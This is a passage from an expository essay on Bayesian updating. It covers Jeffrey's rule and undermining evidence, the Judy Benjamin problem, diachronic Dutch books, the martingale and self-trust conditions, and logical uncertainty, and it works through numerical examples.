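Weisberg blames rigidity for the problem and thinks the requirement about order only makes it easier to see. Jeffrey rejected the certain foundations of the standard view, but his rule still needs a partition to which experience can assign credences directly. Weisberg calls the result "foundationalism with uncertain foundations".

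### Bringing the lamp into the update

Jeffrey never claimed that rigidity always holds, and it fails here. If the cloth turns out not to be red, the merchant will suspect that the lamp made it look red, so her probability for L given "not red" should have risen when she looked. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition that does not meet its condition. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also argues that the case against the rule fails.

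Wagner's objection shows that the rule does not give a wrong answer. Its drawback is that a hidden fact about the lighting could undermine almost any judgement of colour, including the one by candlelight. The merchant's calculation about the sale still holds, as long as the chance that a cloth of a given colour will sell does not depend on the lamp. But she needs another method to update her credences about the lamp.

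Miller adds the lamp to the partition, which gives four cases: a red cloth or some other cloth, under a red lamp or an ordinary one. He notes that Jeffrey had already described how to build such a partition, by combining all the claims that an experience affects directly. The merchant assigns new credences to all four cases at once. She can leave the two red-lamp cases unchanged, because a look under a red lamp gives no evidence of the cloth's color, and shift credence between the other two until her total credence in "red cloth" reaches 0.80.

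Alternatively, she can use virtual evidence and judge how often each of the four cases would produce this look. Suppose three of them would produce it equally often, while a cloth of another colour under an ordinary lamp would do so only 6% as often. She multiplies her old credence in that last case by 0.06, leaves the other three unchanged, and then rescales all four to add up to 1.

| | Before the look | Jeffrey's rule over colour alone | New credences for four cases | Likelihoods for four cases |
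|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cloth, red lamp | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| Red cloth, ordinary lamp | 0.285 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| Other cloth, red lamp | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| Other cloth, ordinary lamp | 0.665 | 0.190 | 0.165 | 0.107 |
| **Red cloth** | **0.30** | **0.80** | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| **Red lamp** | **0.05** | **0.05** | **0.05** | **0.13** |
| **Red cloth, on learning that the lamp is red** | **0.30** | **0.80** | **0.30** | **0.30** |

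The last two columns both let her return to 0.30, but in the first of these she had to supply that answer herself. If she knows only that "red cloth" should be 0.80 and "red lamp" 0.05, her credence in "red cloth and red lamp" could be anything from 0 to 0.05, so her credence in R on learning L could be anything from 0 to 1. She chose 0.015 for the conjunction by thinking about how lamps work, not by applying Jeffrey's rule.

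Weisberg makes this complaint in a later paper, which Miller answers. Weisberg concedes that richer partitions give the right results, but says that the person who builds them has already done the work an update rule was supposed to do. The partitions also grow quickly. Tinted glasses, a drug or a practical joke could each undermine the observation, and each possibility doubles the number of cases. Ten of them, with the colour, give 2,048. Miller replies that ordinary conditioning has the same gap, since no form of conditioning starts from raw experience. This is true, and it shows that Jeffrey's rule is consistent with undermining. But the rule was more useful to the merchant in the candlelight example, where three new credences were enough to settle a question about sales.

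She has less to judge with the likelihoods, only how cloths look under different lamps, and she could test that in a shop. Updating on them also raises her credence in a red lamp from 0.05 to 0.13, as it should, because a red lamp makes the cloth more likely to look red. If she then learns that the cloth is not red, her credence in a red lamp rises to 0.47.

The order doesn't matter either. If she sees the lamp first, the two remaining cases both have a likelihood of 1, so her look leaves her probability at 0.30. This is consistent with Wagner's theorem because her look is no longer an update over colour alone. The four likelihoods are the same in both orders, although the Bayes factor for R is 9.3 in one order and 1 in the other.

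Likelihoods over both variables therefore satisfy both of Weisberg's demands for the lamp, but not for every possible doubt. Suppose the merchant later learns that her tea contained a drug that distorts colour vision. If the drug was not among her cases, and she considered it independent of both cloth and lamp, the two-line proof applies again, and learning about the drug cannot change her opinion about the cloth.

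### Whether ordinary conditioning escapes

If the merchant becomes certain that the cloth is red and conditions on that, she is worse off than with Jeffrey's rule, because her credence in R is stuck at 1.

If she conditions on "the cloth looks red to me", she gets the last column of the table, provided the likelihoods match her conditional credences. Ordinary conditioning can handle the lamp in this way. But "the cloth looks red to me" then has credence 1, and a holist will ask what might undermine that certainty. Weisberg imagines a neurology laboratory phoning to tell you that you are a poor judge of your own colour experiences. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, says that the retreat to appearances "just moves the bump in the carpet". Conditioning instead on "it appears to me that the cloth looks red" would meet the same objection.

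If C. I. Lewis was right that how things look at this moment is beyond doubt, we need no more basic evidence than that, and conditioning avoids the problem entirely. If the holists are right, conditioning can handle only the doubts that a person's likelihoods already allow for. In either case, Weisberg's argument gives no reason to prefer applying Jeffrey's rule to colours rather than conditioning on appearances.

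Gallow proposes a different rule, on which an experience provides evidence with a proviso attached. In his example, Sabeen is 90% confident that the lighting in a room is normal and 10% confident that it is a trick light, and she thinks a cube is equally likely to be red or green. The cube looks red. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is a trick light, she has no evidence about the colour. So she conditions on "red" within the normal cases, leaves the trick cases alone and keeps the weights of the two at 0.9 and 0.1:

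(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95.

If she then learns that the lighting was a trick, her credence in red falls back to 0.5.

Gallow acknowledges two shortcomings in this simple version. The results can depend on the order of the evidence. He fixes this by combining all the evidence first and then applying it to the original credences. An experience also can't change credences about the lighting, even if trick lights usually make things look red. The merchant's lamp makes every cloth look red, so likelihoods suit her better.

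### Judy Benjamin

In the lamp case, the merchant's conditional probabilities should have changed along with her credence in a colour. A person can also learn a conditional probability and nothing else. The standard example comes from Van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981), which borrows its heroine from the film *Private Benjamin*.

Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during war games. Half the terrain is Blue territory and half is Red, and each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. She reaches her own headquarters by radio, and the duty officer says he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters Company area. Then the radio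 gives out. What should her credence be that she is in Blue territory?

The message does not distinguish between the two parts of Blue territory, so they can count as one possibility. Her prior credences are then 1/4 for Red headquarters, 1/4 for Red Second Company and 1/2 for Blue. Jeffrey's rule requires new credences for all three, but the officer has given her only the ratio between two of them.

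Van Fraassen first tries the principle of changing credences as little as possible, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new credences from the old. Let b be Judy's new credence in Blue. The remaining 1 − b must divide 3:1 between the two Red areas, and the divergence comes to

b × ln(b / 0.5) + (1 − b) × ln((1 − b) / 0.5) + (1 − b) × 0.131.

The first two terms measure the change in the balance between Blue and Red, and together they are smallest at b = 0.5. The figure 0.131 is the divergence of a 3/4 to 1/4 split from an even one, or 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5. It counts only in proportion to the credence left in Red, so Judy can reduce the total by moving a little credence to Blue. The total is lowest where

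ln(b / (1 − b)) = 0.131.

That makes the odds on Blue about 1.14 to 1, and b about 0.533.

So Judy becomes more confident that she is in friendly territory, although the officer told her nothing about that. If he had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, her credence in Blue would have risen to 0.58, and her credence approaches 2/3 as his figure approaches 1. Van Fraassen remarks that she seems to "indulge in wishful thinking", more so as the danger grows.

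### Leaving Blue alone

Most people think that Judy's credence in Blue should stay at 0.50. Bradley supports that answer with a rule for changes in conditional belief, called Adams conditioning. Marchetti and Antonucci (2018), in *Imaginary Kinematics*, set out the conditions that define it. For Judy, they are as follows:

- her credence in "headquarters, given Red" takes its new value, 3/4;
- her credence in Red stays the same;
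- her other credences conditional on Blue stay the same;
- so do her credences conditional on each of the two Red areas.

Only one set of credences meets all four. Each Red area's old credence is multiplied by its new conditional probability divided by its old one, and credences within Blue are left alone:

Red headquarters = 0.25 × (0.75 / 0.50) = 0.375;

Red Second Company = 0.25 × (0.25 / 0.50) = 0.125;

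Blue = 0.50.

The derivation is short because the second condition already contains the answer. Adams conditioning therefore gives no reason to keep Blue at 0.50 to anyone who doubts that it should stay there. Judy can use it to revise her other credences once she has judged that the message has no bearing on Blue.

Measuring how close the distributions are doesn't settle the matter either. Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, point out that a suitable distance function also supports the answer 0.50. Swapping the two distributions in the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives such a function. The part that depends on b is then −0.5 × ln(b) − 0.5 × ln(1 − b), which is lowest at b = 0.5. Both directions of the divergence led to Jeffrey's rule for the cloth by candlelight, but they give different answers for Judy.

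### When the probability is 1

The best argument for raising the probability of Blue comes from an extreme message. Suppose the officer had said that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the headquarters area. That appears to tell her that she is not in the Red Second Company area, which held one quarter of her credence. Conditioning on this raises Blue to 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3, the value that minimum divergence approaches as the stated probability approaches 1. If Blue stayed at 0.50 for every probability short of 1, it would have to jump to 2/3 when the probability reached 1. Peter Williams made this point to Van Fraassen, who added it in a note to the paper and thought it might help to justify minimum divergence after all.

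Grove and Halpern reply in *Probability Update* (1997) that the two messages are not the same. They take the officer to be reporting headquarters' opinion, and Judy to be conditioning on the fact that headquarters has that opinion. They assume that she starts with her credence spread evenly over all the opinions headquarters might have about the four areas, that headquarters would always send a truthful message of this form, and that she trusts headquarters enough to adopt its expected opinion as her own. Under these assumptions, headquarters' opinion about Blue is independent of its opinion about where she would be if she were in Red, so her credence in Blue stays at 1/2 whatever figure it sends, even if the figure is 1.

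They admit that the story does not require Judy to make any of these assumptions, and that there is more than one way to spread credence evenly over a range of opinions. How she should respond to the same message does depend on such details, as it did in the Monty Hall puzzle. Suppose the officer would certainly send the extreme message if Judy were in the Red headquarters area and never if she were in the Red Second Company area. If he would also certainly send it when she is in Blue territory, her credence in Blue should be 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25) = 2/3. But if in that case he would be equally likely to name the Second Company area instead, it should be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 1/2.

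Minimum divergence takes no account of any of this, and it has a fault that remains whatever we assume about the officer. It raises the probability of Blue for every figure except 1/2, including figures that favour the Second Company area. Grove and Halpern ask whether Judy, if she knew in advance that the message would give a figure other than 1/2, should become more confident of Blue before hearing it.

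According to Grünwald and Halpern, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proved that no larger space lets conditioning reproduce all the minimum-divergence answers to this problem. Diaconis and Zabell's theorem provides an event to condition on for any one of those answers. But if Judy conditions on whichever message arrives, her old credence in Blue must be the average of her possible new credences, weighted by how likely each message is. That average can't be 0.50 if some of the new credences are above 0.50 and none are below.

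In Van Fraassen's story, the officer admits he doesn't know which territory Judy is in, and nothing suggests that his choice of message depends on where she is. That makes 0.50 the better answer, but for reasons specific to this officer. Grove and Halpern doubt that any mechanical rule will be satisfactory in general.

### Why a finer partition gives no guidance

Bradley has the same doubt about every form of conditioning, including the one he recommends for Judy. He argues that rigidity can fail because one change in belief gives a reason for another. The merchant's new confidence about the cloth gives her grounds to change what she would think of the lamp if the cloth were not red. A change in a conditional belief can also give someone grounds to revise an unconditional one. In such cases, a person has to work out which of her opinions should stay fixed before she can choose a rule.

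Any change in credences over a finite list of possibilities obeys Jeffrey's rule on the finest partition, provided that no credence rises from 0, so the rule may seem to cover all these cases after all. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (2013) adds that someone who starts with no credences of 0 can reach any credences by a series of Jeffrey updates on yes-or-no questions, with no more updates than there are possibilities.

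Judy can get to the Adams answer in two such steps. She first lowers "Red Second Company" from 1/4 to 1/7, which leaves Red headquarters at 2/7 and Blue at 4/7. Then she raises "Red headquarters" to 3/8, and the remaining 5/8 divides into 1/8 for Red Second Company and 1/2 for Blue. Both steps follow Jeffrey's rule exactly. But nothing the officer said supports 1/7, which she uses only because it makes the second step produce the Adams answer. By choosing other numbers, she could reach 0.533 or 0.9 for Blue.

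Weisberg says that without some account of which partition and which numbers an experience calls for, Jeffrey's rule is vacuous. The formula shows why. When a cell contains a single possibility w, the probability of w given that cell is 1 and its probability given any other cell is 0, so the rule reduces to

Q(w) = Q(w) × 1.

If Judy applies Jeffrey's rule with one area in each cell, she gets back only the three credences she put in. Any new credences over the areas would satisfy the rule, whether or not she had a good reason to adopt them. In the candlelight example, by contrast, the merchant's new credences in the three colours constrained her credence in a sale.

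## A bookmaker who bets against changing beliefs

Jeffrey's rule permits almost any change of belief if the partition is fine enough, so an agent who gives up conditioning needs some other constraint. Radical probabilists derive one from bets. A bookmaker who makes all his trades at once can exploit credences only if they are inconsistent with each other. If he can trade today and again tomorrow, he may also be able to exploit how they change. A diachronic Dutch book is a set of bets placed at different times, each fair by the agent's credences when she makes it, that together guarantee her a loss.

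### Five cents lost, snow or no snow

David Lewis devised the best-known diachronic Dutch book to argue for conditioning, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* sets it out in general terms, which we can fill in with numbers.

A commuter has a credence of 0.5 that it will snow tomorrow morning. Her credence that the evening train will be late, given snow, is 0.6, so her credence in both snow and a late train is 0.3. By noon she will know for certain whether it has snowed. If it has, conditioning would give her a credence of 0.6 in a late train, but she plans to adopt 0.5 instead.

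The night before, the bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair. If it snows, he returns at noon and buys a fourth ticket from her, again at her price. The table shows her gain or loss on each ticket, in cents.

| Transaction | No snow | Snow, late train | Snow, train on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "$1 if snow and a late train" for 30 | −30 | +70 | −30 |
| Buys "60 cents if no snow" for 30 | +30 | −30 | −30 |
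| Buys "10 cents if snow" for 5 | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| At noon, if it has snowed, sells "$1 if late train" for 50 | 0 | −50 | +50 |
| **Total** | **−5** | **−5** | **−5** |

The first two tickets amount to a bet that is called off if it does not snow. She pays 60 cents for a dollar ticket on a late train and gets her 60 cents back if there is no snow. If it snows, she in effect sells that ticket back at noon for 50 cents and loses 10 cents. The third ticket spreads this loss evenly, so that she loses 5 cents whatever the weather. If she had planned to move to 0.7, the bookmaker would still have sold her the third ticket but reversed the other three trades, and she would again have lost 5 cents in every case.

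Skyrms proved in 1987 that an agent who plans to condition is safe from this kind of trap. Weisberg explains that a called-off bet made the night before, at the same price, could replace any bet she would accept at noon. All the bets would then be fair by a single coherent set of credences, so her expected gain would be zero, whereas a loss in every case would make it negative.

### What the bookmaker has to know

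The bookmaker has to know the commuter's plan when he sells her the first tickets. If it snows and her probability moves to 0.7, she will charge him 70 cents at noon and finish 15 cents ahead. He can refuse to trade at that price, but then he owes her a dollar if the train is late and has no guaranteed profit.

Van Fraassen concluded in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that someone who commits herself to a rule for changing her beliefs should use conditioning, but that someone with no rule gives the bookmaker no plan to exploit and need not be irrational. *Radical Probabilism* takes the same view. If a bookmaker could predict her next credence when she could not, he would profit from being better informed, which would not expose any fault in her beliefs.

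Even so, Lewis's argument does not give the bookmaker an unfair advantage. Weisberg points out that the bookmaker fixes his strategy in advance and knows no more than the commuter about whether it will snow. If she has announced her plan, they have the same information and he still wins. The argument works against anyone who plans to depart from conditioning, but it doesn't show that everyone should have a plan.

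It also requires her to learn for certain whether it has snowed. At noon, the tickets on snow pay out and she changes her credence in a late train in response. If she had only glimpsed something white through a frosted window, a plan for what to do on learning that it has snowed would not apply.

Patrick Maher raised a different objection, that an agent who looks ahead will refuse the first bets because they lead to a loss. Skyrms (1993) replied in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* that the argument for conditioning holds even under a stricter standard that allows for such foresight.

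### A book against the merchant

Brad Armendt extended the betting argument to Jeffrey's rule in 1980, and Skyrms gave a detailed version in 1987. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006), Skyrms simplified the argument by adding a further stage, at which the agent learns which member of the partition is true.

The merchant who saw a cloth by candlelight has credences of 0.70 in green, 0.25 in blue and 0.05 in violet. Suppose daylight will show her the true colour tomorrow, before the shop opens. Her credence in a sale will then be 0.4 if the cloth is green or blue and 0.8 if it is violet. Jeffrey's rule puts tonight's credence in a sale at 0.42, but suppose she says 0.50.

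The bookmaker charges her 50 cents for a ticket that pays her a dollar if there is a sale. He also pays her 2 cents for a ticket that pays him 40 cents if the cloth is violet, which is a fair price given her credence of 0.05 in violet. In the morning he buys back the first ticket, for 40 cents if the cloth is green or blue and for 80 cents if it is violet. If it is violet, she also owes him 40 cents on the second ticket. Counting the 2 cents he paid her at the start, she loses 8 cents whatever the colour.

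This argument assumes rigidity over the colours but does not require a rule for turning glimpses by candlelight into credences. Skyrms notes that the argument for conditioning needs an assumption similar to rigidity.

### The price of tomorrow's opinion

Even if the merchant keeps her conditional probabilities fixed, the bookmaker may be able to exploit the changes she expects in her credences about colour. Suppose that before she looks at the cloth, her credence in green is 0.30, and she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.20 after she looks. Her expected later credence is then 0.45.

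The bookmaker sells her a forecast ticket for 45 cents, which she considers a fair price. It pays, in dollars, whatever her credence in green is after the look. He also gives her 30 cents for an ordinary ticket that pays a dollar if the cloth is green. After the look, she collects on the forecast ticket and spends exactly that sum buying back the ordinary one. If her credence is now 0.70, for example, both amounts are 70 cents. Whatever her new credence is, she loses 15 cents, the difference between the 45 cents she paid and the 30 cents she received at the start.

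She is safe from this trade only if the two prices match, that is, if today's credence equals today's expectation of tomorrow's:

P_today(A) = E_today[P_tomorrow(A)].

This is the martingale condition, named after a term from the mathematics of fair games. The merchant would meet it if she thought she had a 20% chance of ending at 0.70 and an 80% chance of ending at 0.20, since (0.2 × 0.70) + (0.8 × 0.20) = 0.30, her current credence. The bookmaker doesn't need to know how she will react to the candlelight, because his bets rely only on two opinions she already has, one about the cloth and one about her own future credence. The condition therefore applies even to agents with no update rule, and researchers can also use it to test language models.

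It limits the commuter's freedom too. Suppose she has no idea what she will think about the train if it snows. The bookmaker can sell her the called-off ticket for 60 cents, and then buy from her a forecast ticket on her noon credence in a late train, also called off if it doesn't snow. If she expects that credence to average 0.5 on snowy days, she will charge 50 cents. At noon she pays out on the forecast ticket what she gets for selling back the other, so she loses 10 cents if it snows, and a side bet can again spread the loss. To avoid this, she must expect her noon credence on snowy days to average 0.6. It can still be 0.5 or 0.7 on a given day, as long as she did not expect it to depart from conditioning in a particular direction. Demski states a similar rule, that one should not predictably violate Bayes, but warns that it may need further conditions.

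Skyrms derives the martingale condition from a more general fact about markets. Suppose that apples will cost $1 or $2 tomorrow and oranges will cost $1, while today apples cost $1 and oranges $3. You can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with $2 of the proceeds and keep the third dollar. Tomorrow, one apple will be worth enough to buy the orange you owe. You can make a sure profit like this whenever today's prices are not a weighted average of tomorrow's possible prices, up to a common scale. Credences are prices for tickets, so the same result applies to them.

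Skyrms also derives the ordinary laws of probability this way. If A and B exclude each other, then once the truth comes out, a ticket on "A or B" will be worth exactly as much as a ticket on A and a ticket on B together, so it should cost the same now. This assumes that the truth will come out. But the merchant's credence tomorrow will be settled tomorrow, even if nobody ever finds out the colour of the cloth, so Skyrms thinks that probabilities about future probabilities may be less problematic than probabilities about the world.

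### Trusting a later self

An agent can meet the martingale condition and still give no weight to her future opinions. Suppose the commuter's credence that the train will be late is 0.5, and she thinks it will move to 0.9 or 0.1 by tomorrow with equal probability. The average is 0.5, so she meets the condition. But she may regard the movement as pure noise, in which case she would stay at 0.5 even if she were told now that her credence will be 0.9.

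A stronger condition, self-trust, rules this out:

P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = x) = x.

Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, proposed in 1984, is that today's credence in A should be 0.9 on the supposition that tomorrow's will be 0.9. Averaging over all the values that tomorrow's credence might take gives the martingale condition.

Skyrms derives self-trust from the prices of two tickets. One pays a dollar if tomorrow's credence in a late train is 0.9 and the train is late. The other pays a dollar if tomorrow's credence is 0.9, whether or not the train is late. If tomorrow's credence is 0.9, the tickets will then be worth 90 cents and a dollar. Otherwise, both will be worthless. The first ticket will be worth 0.9 times as much as the second in either case, so it must cost 0.9 times as much today. The ratio of the two prices is today's credence that the train will be late, conditional on tomorrow's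 credence being 0.9, so this conditional credence must also be 0.9.

So a coherent agent with no update rule still conditions on the fact that her new credences are what they are. This event resembles the one Diaconis and Zabell constructed from the merchant's reaction, except that here the agent has credences about it beforehand. Skyrms points out that the event is nothing like the evidence C. I. Lewis had in mind, which concerned how things look.

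Self-trust cannot hold for every proposition. One counterexample is the claim "tomorrow your credence in this very claim will be below 0.5". If you learned that your credence tomorrow will be 0.4, you would know that the claim is true and should believe it to degree 1, not 0.4 as self-trust requires. Demski acknowledges that the condition is a bit too strong and reports that work on logical induction, a theory of credences about mathematics, replaces it with a slightly weaker one.

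### Certainty that beliefs will settle

If the martingale condition holds every day forever, the agent should be certain that her credences will eventually converge. To see why, we can imagine a trader who buys a dollar ticket on A when her credence is 0.4 or lower, sells it back to her when her credence reaches 0.6 or higher, and then waits for her credence to fall to 0.4 again. She considers each trade fair, so she must expect his average profit to be zero. But he makes at least 20 cents on every completed cycle, and at any time he can be losing at most 40 cents on an unsold ticket. So she must expect no more than two cycles on average, since 2 × 20 = 40. She must therefore give endless cycles zero probability, because any positive probability would make the average infinite.

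The same reasoning applies to any pair of levels. A conclusion about all pairs at once, over an infinite series of days, requires countable additivity, which extends the rule for adding probabilities to infinite lists of possibilities. Skyrms obtains it by allowing countably many bets. The martingale convergence theorem then implies that a coherent agent has credence 1 that her credences will converge. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, did not accept countable additivity as a requirement. Skyrms reports that *It All Adds Up* (Zabell 2002) recovers a version of the result with only finitely many bets at each time.

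These theorems concern what an agent must believe about her future credences. They do not ensure that those credences actually settle, even if she is coherent every day.

### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

*Radical Probabilism* illustrates this failure with a fair coin that an agent is certain is biased. She starts by giving probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses: the chance of heads is 1/3, or it is 2/3. She then conditions on every toss.

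Heads is twice as probable on the second hypothesis as on the first, and tails is half as probable. So each head doubles the odds on "2/3" and each tail halves them:

odds on "2/3" = 2^(heads − tails).

When heads is seven ahead, the odds are 128 to 1 and her credence in "2/3" is over 0.99; when tails is seven ahead, her credence is under 0.01. With a fair coin, the lead is a random walk, which reaches every whole number infinitely often with probability 1. Her credence therefore swings forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Whenever the lead returns to zero, her credence returns to 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 2/3 or 1/3.

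Her predictions are also poor. Most of the time she is nearly certain of one hypothesis, so her probability for heads on the next toss is about 2/3 or 1/3. Under the logarithmic score, either prediction has an average penalty of about 0.75 per toss, compared with 0.69 for saying 1/2 every time. Demski thinks a rational agent would notice the pattern and stop raising her credence so far, knowing that it will fall sharply again.

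Yet this agent meets the martingale condition at every toss. When her credence in "2/3" is 2/3, she gives heads a probability of 5/9. Heads would raise her credence to 4/5 and tails would lower it to 1/2, so her expected credence after the toss is (5/9 × 4/5) + (4/9 × 1/2) = 2/3. She also satisfies the convergence theorem. She is certain that one side will eventually stay ahead and that her credence will settle near 0 or 1. Her prior gave probability 0 to the sort of sequence that a fair coin produces.

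Demski presents convergence as a property that radical probabilists have and defenders of conditioning lack. The theorems of Skyrms and Zabell do not support that contrast, because they also cover an agent who updates by conditioning. Demski's own proof uses a bookmaker who buys when the agent's credence is low and sells when it is high, and he concedes that this proof belongs to logical induction.

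In the coin example, when tails is one ahead, a bookmaker can pay 33 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the chance of heads is 2/3. He can sell it back for 67 cents when heads is one ahead. If the coin is fair, he can repeat this forever. But if the chance of heads is really 1/3, heads might never take the lead, and he would be left with a worthless ticket. Because his profit isn't guaranteed, this isn't a Dutch book by the usual definition. Logical induction uses a stricter standard, which also rules out credences that let him make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses, so under it credences do have to settle.

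In Demski's dialogue, the defender of conditioning replies that she had a bad prior, and that a prior allowing for every possible bias would handle the fair coin. One such prior yields Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the probability of heads at (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). Jeffrey's character then suggests a coin that lands in runs, each five times as long as the last: 5 heads, 25 tails, 125 heads and so on. The probability given by Laplace's rule then swings forever between about 5/6 and 1/6. The defender can add a hypothesis about runs, and the two can keep answering each other in this way. Demski isn't sure who would win. He suspects that any prior general enough to guarantee convergence will be either uncomputable or "really dumb".

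### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if the things she believes to degree 0.8 happen 80% of the time, and likewise for other credences. The agent with the fair coin is badly calibrated, since she often gives heads a probability of nearly 2/3, but it comes up only half the time. Conditioning will never correct this, because neither of her hypotheses implies that her forecasts are poor.

A bookmaker could profit from someone whose 80% predictions come true 90% of the time. She would sell him dollar tickets on them for 85 cents each, and each would pay him 90 cents on average. His profit again isn't certain, because he could have a run of bad luck. Demski says logical induction counts this as a valid way to exploit an agent, so calibration follows there, but he isn't sure about other versions of radical probabilism. Self-trust implies only that an agent *expects* to be calibrated, because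 she thinks a claim she will believe with 80% confidence has an 80% chance of being true.

| Setting | Do credences settle? | Are they calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on a fixed prior | The agent is certain they will, but they may not if all her hypotheses are false | She expects so, with no guarantee |
| Coherence over an endless series of days (Skyrms, Zabell) | As above | As above |
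| Logical induction | Yes | Yes, according to Demski |

### The belief-altering pill

Tests that refer only to an agent's own expectations have another limitation. Suppose the commuter is about to take a psychedelic pill that will change her credence that the train will be late to 0.9 or 0.1 at random. Her credence is now 0.5, so she meets the martingale condition. But she fails the test of self-trust because, surely sensibly, she doesn't treat a belief caused by a drug as a reason to think the train will be late.

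But a bookmaker can exploit it. Tonight she sells him a ticket on a late train for 50 cents, with the sale called off unless her credence tomorrow is 0.9. If it is 0.9, she buys the ticket back for 90 cents and loses 40 cents. She also pays 20 cents tonight for a side bet that pays her 40 cents if her credence is 0.9, so she loses 20 cents either way. This is Lewis's book again, with "my credence will be 0.9" in place of snow. The bookmaker doesn't need to know her update rule, because the condition of the bet fixes tomorrow's price.

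Ordinary life has milder versions of the pill. David Christensen discussed someone who knows she will be drunk, and William Talbott discussed someone who knows she will forget. Tonight you are certain of what you had for dinner, but a year from now your credence in it may be 0.1. Self-trust would require you to doubt it now. Even the martingale condition is wrong here, because you expect your credence to fall.

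Van Fraassen accepted the betting argument and concluded that rationality requires Reflection, but Weisberg estimates that the principle is "almost universally rejected". Christensen argued that the agent never considers all the bets fair at the same time, because she makes some before her beliefs change and some after. The commuter can predict tonight that she will make bad bets tomorrow. Her sure loss is a good reason to avoid bookmakers after taking the pill, but it does not show that anything is wrong with her credences now.

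This also weakens the argument for the martingale condition, because the merchant's sure loss came from bets made before and after her credence changed. She should match today's credence to the one she expects to have tomorrow only if she expects to learn about the cloth by looking at it. If she thought the candle gave off fumes that made everyone believe the cloth was green, she should keep her credence at 0.30 and decline to trade after looking.

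Van Fraassen later defended a weaker principle, General Reflection, which requires only that a present credence be some mixture of the credences one foresees. In simple cases, it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. This lets the commuter stay at 0.5, but if the pill always produced a credence of 0.9, she would have to adopt 0.9 tonight. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who conditions will obey the principle automatically. Weisberg replies that this holds only for someone who *thinks* she will condition, expects her evidence to form a partition and knows her present conditional credences. He doubts that rationality requires any of this. The commuter does not expect to condition, because she knows about the pill.

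Other proposals build trust into the principle. According to Weisberg, Adam Elga holds that you should defer to a later self, or to another person, whose judgement you trust absolutely and who has all the relevant information you have. The drunk fails the first condition, and the forgetful diner fails the second. Rachael Briggs extends the idea to later selves who are only partly trustworthy or well informed. Both proposals say how to use a judgement of trust, but you still have to make that judgement yourself.

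Demski responds to the pill case by saying that a radical probabilist defers to the next result of a "virtuous epistemic process", not to whatever she happens to believe next. Thinking hard about a problem is such a process for her, and taking the pill interrupts it. She can't substitute someone else's process either, because two people may each be rational by these standards without either trusting the other, however long the other has thought. Demski's account plausibly describes what people do, but it does not follow from the betting conditions, and he gives no test for which processes are virtuous. He admits that people don't understand their own thinking clearly enough to specify exactly what would continue it well and what would disrupt it.

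*Radical Probabilism Revisited* (Zynda 2006) argues that a radical probabilist can consistently call probabilities subjective and also call some probabilistic judgements better than others. The commuter's case partly supports this, because she can use her present, subjective credences about drugs and reasoning to decide that the pill is a poor guide to trains. But she cannot derive that decision from coherence alone. Someone who believed the pill gave insight into railway timetables could defer to it and still satisfy every condition in the betting arguments.

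The problem is easier for an agent that runs a known program. The agent can defer to what the program would compute with more time, and refuse to defer to a result corrupted by a faulty memory chip.

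## A number that is probably prime

A reasoner who defers to her own further thinking expects it to change her credences, even if she learns nothing new from outside. Suppose she wants to know whether a particular 100-digit odd number is prime. About one in 115 odd numbers of that size is prime, so she starts with odds of 1 to 114. A proof would take a while, so she runs a quick test, due to Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, that uses a second number picked at random each time. A prime always passes the test, and a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. Each pass therefore multiplies her odds on "prime" by at least 4. Seven passes multiply them by at least 4^7 = 16,384, which brings them to about 144 to 1 and her credence to just over 99%.

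She only did arithmetic, though it looks like conditioning on seven observations. The digits already determined whether the number was prime and, once she had picked the second number, how each test would come out.

### Certain of every theorem

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone who knows a computer's program might not know what it will print. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see, in which case she has to look. Or she may not have had time to work out what the program does, for example if it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. This second kind of uncertainty is logical uncertainty, and she can reduce it by thinking, without any new observation.

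Lecture slides by Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference. A person's credence that a ten-sided die has landed on 7 should stay at 10% however long she thinks about it. If she has a snapshot of the die, thinking helps a little, and her credence might rise from 10% after a minute to 15% after a day. Her credence that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7 should also be about 10% after a minute, but should fall to 1% after a day and eventually to 0, because the digit is not a 7.

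Standard probability theory cannot describe that last change. If A implies B, coherence requires P(A) to be no greater than P(B), because B is true in every case where A is. If our 100-digit number is prime, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is prime, since anything implies a mathematical truth. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the number is prime as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the number is composite, then by the same reasoning her credence in "prime" must be 0. Coherence therefore rules out both the initial credence of 1 in 115 and the final credence of 99%.

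Conditioning on the test results doesn't help. A coherent reasoner would already have given probability 1 to each test's result, given the number she picked for that test, so seeing the result would change nothing.

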